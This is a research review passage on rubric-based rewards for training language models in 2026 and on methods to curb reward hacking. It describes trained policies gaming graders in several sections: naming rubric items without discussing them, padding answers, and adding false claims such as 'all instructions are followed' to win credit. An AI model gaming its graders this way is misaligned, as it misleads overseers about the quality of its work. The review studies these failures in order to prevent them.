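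Testing ways of combining scores on a fixed set of answers might not reveal any of this. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four schemes for choosing the better of two existing answers. With DeepSeek as the grader, accuracy was 73.2 percent for a plain weighted sum and between 72.2 and 72.6 percent for the others. All four schemes were weighted averages of some kind, so the comparison did not test strict grouping. It also involved no training, and small differences in ranking can matter more once a policy starts to search for answers that score well.

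### Reading the incentive before training

If adding up rule scores rewards the wrong behavior, that should be detectable before any policy has learned to exploit it. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical prompts, edited them to imitate what trained policies do, and graded them again. The table shows how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Sum | Groups | Whole list | ProRubric |
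|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a rubric item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

When rule scores are added up, an answer can drop its most important recommendation, name one extra item, and score about six points higher if the effects add. Grouping removes the reward for naming the extra item. It does not heavily penalize the missing recommendation, probably because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the group that contained it, and a failed group cannot lose more points. Grouping the original criteria barely penalized the needless test, so that case shows what failure clauses can add.

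The researchers then compared medicine with three other domains, using 200 prompts per domain and four general criteria, including whether the answer deals with the main request first and avoids repetition. The medical change in this table therefore comes from a different test than the 54.1 and 26.0 above. The last two columns show how much summed reward an answer gets for naming an item and for adding correct, relevant material that no criterion requires.

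| Domain | Appropriateness after training on the sum | After ProRubric | Naming an item | Unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Both kinds of addition raised reward most in medicine, which also had the largest decline. Science rubrics require specifics such as a particular derivation, which a policy cannot supply just by mentioning a name, so the researchers attribute the decline there to real but unnecessary elaboration. Outside medicine, the editing test predicts the changes poorly. Both edits raised reward less in science than in dialogue, yet science declined more. Writing improved, even though extra material raised its reward about as much as in dialogue, and the researchers do not know why. The domains also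 differ in their rubrics, with about 7.5 criteria per science question and around 30 elsewhere, so four domains are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric.

The benefit of changing only the aggregation also depends on the domain. In dialogue, whole-list scoring and verbatim grouping both recovered most of the loss. In science, neither recovered more than 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5 on average. Rewriting the science criteria one by one did not help much either, so the larger gain seems to require both rewriting and grouping.

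### Prerequisites and hidden weights

A sum can also give credit for meeting one criterion when the answer fails another that the first depends on. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) studies this problem. In one of its examples, a rubric asks an answer to explain that a potassium level of 3.9 is normal and to conclude that low potassium is probably not the cause of the symptoms. An answer that calls the level dangerously low but reaches the same conclusion still earns the points for the conclusion. The grader has judged that criterion correctly, but the answer lacks the reasoning that should support it.

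Their method, GEAR, uses a language model to mark which criteria depend on which others. It then discounts a criterion when its prerequisite is doubtful:

adjusted score = p × [q + (1 − q)λ]

Here p is the grader's score for the criterion, q is the adjusted score of its prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit the criterion keeps if its prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. Suppose the conclusion about potassium scores 0.9 but the explanation scores 0.1. If the explanation is a strong prerequisite, the conclusion's score falls to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. If the explanation had scored 0.9, the conclusion's score would have been about 0.83.

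Lv and colleagues trained policies on medical, writing and legal prompts, with three runs for each reward. They scored the results with a stronger grader than the one used in training.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Discounting at random did not help, as the Qwen score fell to 65.6 when the researchers shuffled the links between criteria. They also tried writing each prerequisite into the text of the dependent criterion and then adding up the scores. This gave an average of 70.2 across the two policies, compared with 66.5 for the plain sum and 73.3 for GEAR. Stating the dependency, without changing the formula, thus produced more than half of GEAR's improvement over the plain sum.

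People also compared 250 pairs of answers and, excluding ties, preferred those from GEAR to those from policies trained on the sum in 72.9 percent of comparisons. But they judged how well the answers fit the rubric, and the main scores also come from rubrics. The experiment therefore shows that GEAR's policies met rubrics better. It did not test whether GEAR prevents the decline in overall quality that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

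The strict rule did worse than a sum here, while strict grouping did better in the medical experiment. Noise in the grader could explain part of the difference. If a grader recognizes each satisfied criterion 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect answer passes a group of eight criteria only 43 percent of the time. ProRubric's grader makes one judgment about the whole group, so errors do not compound this way. The two experiments also measured different things. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* also has a strict rule for essential criteria, but does not measure the rule's effect by training a policy without it.

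Requiring an answer to meet every criterion does not stop a policy from fooling the grader. The policy trained by He and colleagues earned a reward only when the grader judged that its answer met every criterion, so easy criteria could not make up for a missed one. In early runs, the policy learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the grader into accepting criteria the answer did not meet.

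Equal weights can hide another imbalance when the grader gives scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, point out that a criterion's influence is its weight times the gap between the grader's average scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. Suppose the grader averages 0.95 for answers that meet an obvious criterion and 0.05 for those that don't, but 0.6 and 0.4 for a subtle one. With equal weights, the obvious criterion counts 4.5 times as much. If the subtle criteria are also the important ones, an answer can more easily make up for failing them by meeting the obvious ones.

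On one dataset, a Mistral-7B grader ranked 99.0 percent of pairs correctly when the imbalance favored the better answer, but only 86.4 percent when it favored the worse one. Rescaling every criterion to have the same score gap made the rankings less accurate overall, partly because it magnified the noise in criteria the grader could barely judge. Fan and colleagues got better results by limiting the score gap any one criterion could create between two answers.

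*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces assigned points with a model from educational testing. The model estimates an answer's quality from which criteria the answer meets, how difficult each criterion is, and how well each one separates good answers from poor ones. A policy trained this way scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on hard medical and science criteria than one trained the ordinary way. In the model's standard form, though, the estimate still depends on a weighted sum of the verdicts, so meeting enough easy criteria can make up for missing a hard one.

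### Missing rules or compensation?

Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed missing rules for the worse medical answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tests that explanation by adding one criterion to every rubric. The criterion is that the answer should address the question directly, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The table shows the effect on appropriateness.

| Reward | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
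|---|---|---|
| Sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Whole list | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the missing criterion helped about as much as changing how the criteria were combined, and the two effects were nearly independent. Switching from the sum to whole-list scoring gained about 10 points with or without the new criterion, and adding the criterion gained 7 to 8 points with either scoring method. Together, the two changes recovered 18 of the 28 points lost.

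The added criterion had far more influence than an ordinary one because it received as much weight as an average ProRubric group, or between a sixth and a third of the total when the scores are summed. This may explain why it helped more than the two general criteria that Ryu and colleagues added, although the two experiments used different measures of quality. The result also makes the missing-rule explanation look stronger than it is, because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria.

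The criterion mostly discouraged extra material and did not reliably catch errors. The training grader marked it as unmet for 54 percent of the untrained model's answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated about half of a sample of those verdicts as unwarranted. Adding rubric terms to the answers raised the share marked unmet to 82 percent, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57 percent.

Compensation best explains why a policy can gain points from superficial mentions while omitting the key decision, and why the same criteria work better when the policy can't earn points for each one separately. Missing rules explain why a needless test loses no points when scores are summed, and why no grouping of the original criteria restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. ProRubric partly addresses both problems because its failure clauses name faults that the original rubric left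 out. Removing those clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between seeds.

Grader error probably accounts for some of what remains. A judge from the training grader's family credited 27.5 percent of the physicians' positive criteria on the untrained model's answers when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not. After training on the sum, that share rose to about 45 percent. Long answers may have led the more lenient judge to accept advice that was present but hard to find.

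ProRubric's answers were still about 9,800 characters long, more than three times the length of the untrained model's, because a policy can always earn more by adding material for another group. When judging medical answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers to ProRubric's in 33 percent of the comparisons it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80 percent. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions scored without a rubric, ProRubric and the untrained model both scored about 65 percent, while training on the sum lowered the score to 62.6 percent.

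## August to October 2026: repairs to rubrics and to single-score rewards

ProRubric groups criteria, which changes how much each one contributes to the reward but leaves the rubric fixed during training. The policy then has hundreds of steps to find and repeat whatever the rubric or its grader wrongly rewards. Between August and October 2026, researchers published several repairs that hide, test or rewrite parts of the rubric, and one that keeps a single-score reward model and adds written penalties as gaming appears.

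### Adding criteria during training

Two methods from 2025 had already let a rubric change while the policy trained. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why this might help. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same 9 points as one that stays on the subject. Anyone comparing the two answers can see the digression, which the rubric's author could hardly have predicted.

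Before each update, their method pairs eight of the current policy's answers with eight from an earlier version of the policy. OpenAI's o3-mini looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight criteria to the rubric.

Rezaei and colleagues also derived a limit on the harm that missing criteria can do to a training update:

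error in the update ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) × total weight of the missing criteria

The square root measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to a change in its parameters. The limit holds because a missing yes-or-no criterion can change the reward by no more than its weight. The limit assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and that the grader judges each one correctly, so it covers missing criteria but not grader error or compensation.

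They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy and tested it on new prompts with fixed, human-written rubrics. This policy did better than policies trained on the human rubrics alone or on a language model's overall rating. Across all tests, which included multiple-choice science questions, the gain over fixed rubrics was at most 8 percent.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads all the agent's answers to a question and writes new criteria, including negative ones for tricks it detects. For example, a negative criterion can penalize copying passages word for word from web pages, which could otherwise raise the agent's citation score. To limit the amount of grading, the method drops criteria on which every answer scores the same and keeps those on which scores vary most.

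Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The training also rewarded good formatting, searching and citations, so the gain doesn't show how much the changing rubric contributed.

### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, describes a method that removes a new random selection of each rubric's criteria at every training step, usually 30 or 50 percent of them, and computes the reward from the rest. At least three criteria always remain, and their wording never changes. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores stay comparable.

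The idea comes from dropout in neural networks, which randomly switches off units to keep the network from relying too much on any one of them. Many automatically written rubrics contain generic criteria such as "well-organized". If a policy learns that a tidy bulleted summary always satisfies that criterion, a fixed rubric rewards the summary at every step and on every prompt that uses the criterion. With dropout, the criterion is sometimes left out, so the summary earns nothing from it.

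Dropout gives the policy a noisier signal from an answer whose lead depends on one criterion than from one whose lead is spread over several. Suppose two answers each beat their group's average by 2 points, one on a single criterion and the other by half a point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a one-half chance of being hidden, both lead by 1 point on average, but the standard deviation is 1 point for the first answer and 0.5 for the second. The researchers offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it explains their results.

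They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to prompts from other datasets, against rubrics the policy had never trained on. Claude costs 20 times as much, and its score served as the gold measure. The researchers tracked two signs of gaming:

- The *proxy–gold gap* is GPT-4o-mini's score minus Claude's.
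- The *overclaim fraction* is the share of all criteria that GPT-4o-mini marks as met and Claude rejects.

The overclaim fraction counts all criteria, while the exploitation rate of Mahmoud and colleagues counts only newly credited ones. The size of the proxy–gold gap means little by itself, since one grader may be stricter than the other. But in ordinary medical training, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72 percent. A constant difference in strictness cannot make the two scores move in opposite directions.

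The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter policies. All columns except the peak are averages over steps 400 to 600, well after the decline began.

| Training | Peak gold score | Late gold score | Proxy–gold gap | Overclaim fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
| Medicine, half hidden | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
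| Science, half hidden | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half of it hidden. The advantage lasted when the researchers continued training for two full passes over the data. Hiding 60 percent of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little.

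The researchers also tried giving more weight to criteria on which the policy's answers differ, and the late gold score in medicine fell to 27.0. They suspect this puts more pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to game. *DR Tulu* selects criteria in a similar way, but it also keeps writing new ones, which may offset the problem.

The smaller gains could be due to chance. The researchers repeated only one dropout setting, a 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria hidden. Compared with training on the full rubric, one run's late gold score was 3 points higher, at 26.2, and the other's was slightly lower, at 23.1. The 7-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance, though it comes from a single run.

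Dropout is less effective when a rubric contains near-duplicate criteria. For example, a rubric about a common elbow injury in toddlers has two differently worded criteria that ask for the peak age of 2 to 3 years. If each has a one-half chance of being hidden, both are hidden only a quarter of the time, so a sentence stating that age usually still earns credit. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group together. It raised the late gold score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout in the comparisons the researchers chose. The 2.8-point gain comes from the setting with repeated runs, and it falls to less than a point when both runs of each method are averaged.

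Dropout mainly addresses grader error, and the lower overclaim fraction suggests that it helps. But a random half of an incomplete rubric is still incomplete, and the reward is still a sum in which meeting easy criteria can make up for missing hard ones. The elbow rubric even requires each of two names for the injury to appear at least twice, and dropout only applies that requirement less often. The gold grader comes from a different company and uses different rubrics, so the check is fairly independent, but the grader still scores answers against lists of criteria. The researchers did not ask judges to compare whole answers without a rubric, which is how Mahmoud and colleagues found that better-scoring medical answers were worse.

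### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps in a rubric before any policy trains on it. In one of their examples, a rubric asks only whether an answer names the capital of France. An answer that names Paris and places it in Asia gets full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, uses a language model to produce such answers deliberately:

1. An attacker reads the rubric and writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task. It also describes the fault.
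2. The grader checks that the answer gets full marks. A judge that cannot see the rubric then decides whether the fault is real and serious.
3. If both checks succeed, another model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria remain intact.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

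Yang and colleagues first tested how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score. Their method raised average accuracy across nine test sets from 70.1 to 77.1 percent. Accuracy reached only 71.7 percent when they described possible faults without writing an answer, and 72.8 percent when they wrote full-mark answers that weren't deliberately bad. The method thus needed a concrete bad answer, probably because some of the imagined faults weren't real, so the revisions penalized good answers.

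The number of criteria per rubric hardly changed (from 4.4 to 4.7 on one set of tests), so most of the improvement came from better criteria. With so few criteria, many pairs must tie. Ties counted as half correct, so some of the gain may come from breaking them.

The researchers then trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

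| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.9 | 53.5 | 28.9 |
| Written from the prompt | 30.2 | 54.1 | 29.6 |
| Refined with strong answers | 31.9 | 55.0 | 30.0 |
| RubricArmor | 33.6 | 56.6 | 32.2 |

Scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rose with RubricArmor, even after adjustment for length and style. Both benchmarks compare whole answers without the training rubric, so they could detect faults that the rubrics still missed. The gains are therefore better evidence of quality than another rubric score, but they cover general requests, not the medical prompts on which Mahmoud and colleagues saw the largest declines. The judge, GPT-4.1, may also share weaknesses with the training grader, GPT-4.1-mini, that a policy can exploit.

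Yang and colleagues call their evidence of reduced gaming "indirect". They did not plot reward against quality during training, which would show whether a repaired rubric delays overoptimization. They also did not test the finished rubrics against a different attacker model. By default, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite played every role except the grader, so a fault that it does not detect could survive every round.

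RubricArmor's attacks target missing or vaguely worded criteria. They cannot reveal compensation, where meeting some criteria makes up for failing another, because an attack counts only if the answer meets every criterion. With five equally weighted criteria, an answer that fails only the most important one still earns 80 percent of the reward, but RubricArmor would not count it as a successful attack.

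### Revising criteria in response to mistakes

RubricArmor runs entirely before training, so it can miss tricks that only a trained policy would find. Fan and Yoon designed MetaRubric to stop graders from crediting content that an answer does not contain. It combines stricter grading with changes to the rubric during training.

For each criterion, the grader gives three scores from 0 to 1. They measure whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The criterion earns the lowest of the three. Suppose a criterion requires asking where the patient lives, and the answer never asks. Even if the grader gives it 0.9 for satisfying the criterion, a 0 for containing the question means that it earns nothing. Fan and Yoon then compute

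rubric reward = min(weighted score, support for all claims) × (1 + Q)/2

where Q is the lowest of three ratings for relevance, coherence and concision. An unsupported claim or needless padding can therefore reduce the reward even if no criterion mentions it. The reduction for padding is limited, since an answer with Q = 0 still keeps half of its reward.

Two other parts of the method discourage generic answers. Each training prompt is paired with a copy that changes one important fact, such as a patient's age from 40 to 60, so advice that ignores age should fail one of the two rubrics. On most tasks, a small language model also reads the policy's answer and takes a multiple-choice test about the case. The policy earns extra reward if the answer contains enough information for the small model to choose correctly.

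After each stage of training, MetaRubric updates the rubric in two ways. It first puts more weight on kinds of criteria that the policy often fails:

new weight = base weight × exp(τ), where τ increases by 0.1 × (group's failure rate − average failure rate)

If the policy fails one group of criteria 60 percent of the time and the average failure rate is 40 percent, that group's weight increases by about 2 percent. No weight can rise by more than 20 percent over the whole run.

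MetaRubric also rewrites unclear criteria, so "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a revision only if agreement with reference verdicts improves by more than 2 percentage points on 20 held-out cases and a reviewer finds the meaning unchanged. By the end, it had revised 45 percent of the HealthBench criteria.

The table compares MetaRubric with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that changes the learning algorithm. PubMedQA consists of questions about medical research with yes, no or maybe answers. The HealthBench-Hard figure is the accuracy part of the score.

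| Training | PubMedQA, 4B | PubMedQA, 8B | HealthBench-Hard, 4B | HealthBench-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| GRPO | 72.4 | 70.0 | 10.6 | 7.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | 76.6 | 76.4 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| MetaRubric | 78.4 | 76.8 | 13.0 | 10.3 |

PubMedQA is the most independent check because its answers can be scored without a judge. MetaRubric beat GRPO there by 6 to 7 points, but Dr. GRPO achieved most of that gain without MetaRubric. MetaRubric's lead over Dr. GRPO was 0.4 to 1.8 points, which is no larger than the standard error on 500 questions, and Fan and Yoon ran each setting only once.

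Their other experiments make it hard to tell what helped. Keeping the rubric's wording and weights fixed lowered the 4B policy's HealthBench-Hard score by 3.2 points, to slightly below ordinary GRPO's, so the stricter grading and other additions did not help on that benchmark without a changing rubric. But a new policy trained from the start on the finished rubric scored only 9.0. Fan and Yoon suggest that the sequence of revisions matters because each one targets the mistakes the policy is making at the time. The difference could also be due to chance, or the final rubric may be no better than the original.

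The results do not show directly that undeserved credit fell, because Fan and Yoon do not report how much of it policies trained with MetaRubric received. GPT-5.4-mini also graded the training answers, proposed the revisions and supplied the reference verdicts, so better agreement may only mean that the model's own judgments became more consistent. GPT-5.5 judged the final HealthBench answers, which is a stronger check, but it comes from the same company.

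MetaRubric hardly changes how far success on some criteria can make up for failure on others. Its base weights run from 4 for a desirable extra to 8 for avoiding something dangerous, so two extras can make up for a dangerous recommendation.

### Gamed graders in other training runs

In *OPD Before RL*, some answers that claimed to be complete lacked the derivation or explanation the user had requested. MetaRubric is meant to prevent this kind of gaming. After 600 steps, all eight answers to a prompt received full marks in 41 percent of cases. In those cases, the policy could not learn from the rubric scores which answer was better, even if some only claimed to be complete.

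Meta had seen similar claims in its early runs in 2025. Most of the detailed accounts from 2026 come from experiments on small open models, including experiments at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. These experiments show that ordinary training can produce this behavior, but not how common it is in the largest commercial models.

### Adding penalties to a single-score model

In October 2026, researchers at the health-care company Sword Health tried to repair a reward from the other direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* argues that a preference model can capture qualities that are hard to write down. Their method, Dynalize, therefore keeps that model's single score and subtracts points for specific faults:

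reward = reward model score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

The list of penalties starts empty. Every five steps, GLM 5.2, a large language model, reads 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 prompts. It looks for faults in the answers labeled as scoring above average for their prompt under the reward model, because training is about to reinforce them. It writes each penalty as a short description that a judge can check on a single answer. One reads, in part, "asks two or more distinct questions in a single turn".

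The method adds at most one penalty to the list at a time, and only if the penalty has evidence from at least two prompts and does not overlap with an existing one. A smaller model then checks every training answer against the whole list. If no answer in a step triggers a penalty, the method removes that penalty.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counseling clients and writing short stories. They tested the counseling policy on MindEval, in which a judge scores conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6. For fiction, they used a writing benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

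| Reward | Counseling, best | Counseling, final | Fiction, best | Fiction, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while quality fell. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic". With penalties, the best scores were higher and the later decline was much smaller. The same pattern appeared when the counseling policy trained on multi-turn conversations.

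GLM both wrote the penalties and scored the benchmarks, so its scores may have been biased toward policies that avoided the faults it had listed. To check, the researchers had two models from other developers score the same counseling conversations. Both models' scores also declined with the reward model alone and were clearly higher with the penalties. The researchers did not check the fiction results this way. About half of the counseling gain came from one of MindEval's five scores, which covers natural, unformulaic language. The score for clinical accuracy rose by only 0.19 points, so the penalties mostly prevented a decline in style.

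Dynalize in effect combines the two kinds of reward, as OpenAI's rule-based rewards did in 2024, but it writes its rules during training from faults that the reward model already rewards. Its rules can only subtract points, and a high enough score from the reward model can still outweigh them. The penalty was 0.5 for both tasks, although average reward model scores reached about 1 in counseling and 12 in fiction. If scores also differed more between competing stories than between competing counseling responses, a policy could outweigh a penalty more easily in fiction.

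The penalties reduced the listed faults in new conversations, from an average of more than four per reply for the policy trained without them to fewer than two for the policy trained with them. But a fault has to spread before GLM can detect it, and "Okay" became more common in both runs until a penalty covered it. Variants of penalized faults also kept appearing. GLM wrote a penalty for unrequested scientific explanations at step 25, then four more for similar explanations between steps 57 and 177. The policy may have found new ways to lecture clients, or the check for overlap may have failed to stop GLM from penalizing the same habit several times.

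The researchers also tested whether they could use the discovered faults to repair the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs of replies to its 30,000 training examples, each with one reply that triggered a penalty and one that did not. Accuracy on ordinary test data rose only from 78.5 to 78.6 percent, and a policy trained against the new model again improved and then declined. GLM now found some new faults, such as telling clients that their remarks were "really useful" and ending conversations with one-word replies. The researchers describe the new list of faults as mostly different, but both lists include stacked questions and long restatements of the client's words.

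Retraining had worked better for Bukharin and colleagues in 2025, perhaps because they repeated it with newly found attacks, while the Sword Health team retrained only once. The new pairs may also have preserved some of the old model's errors, because every preferred reply had to be in the top quarter of that model's scores.
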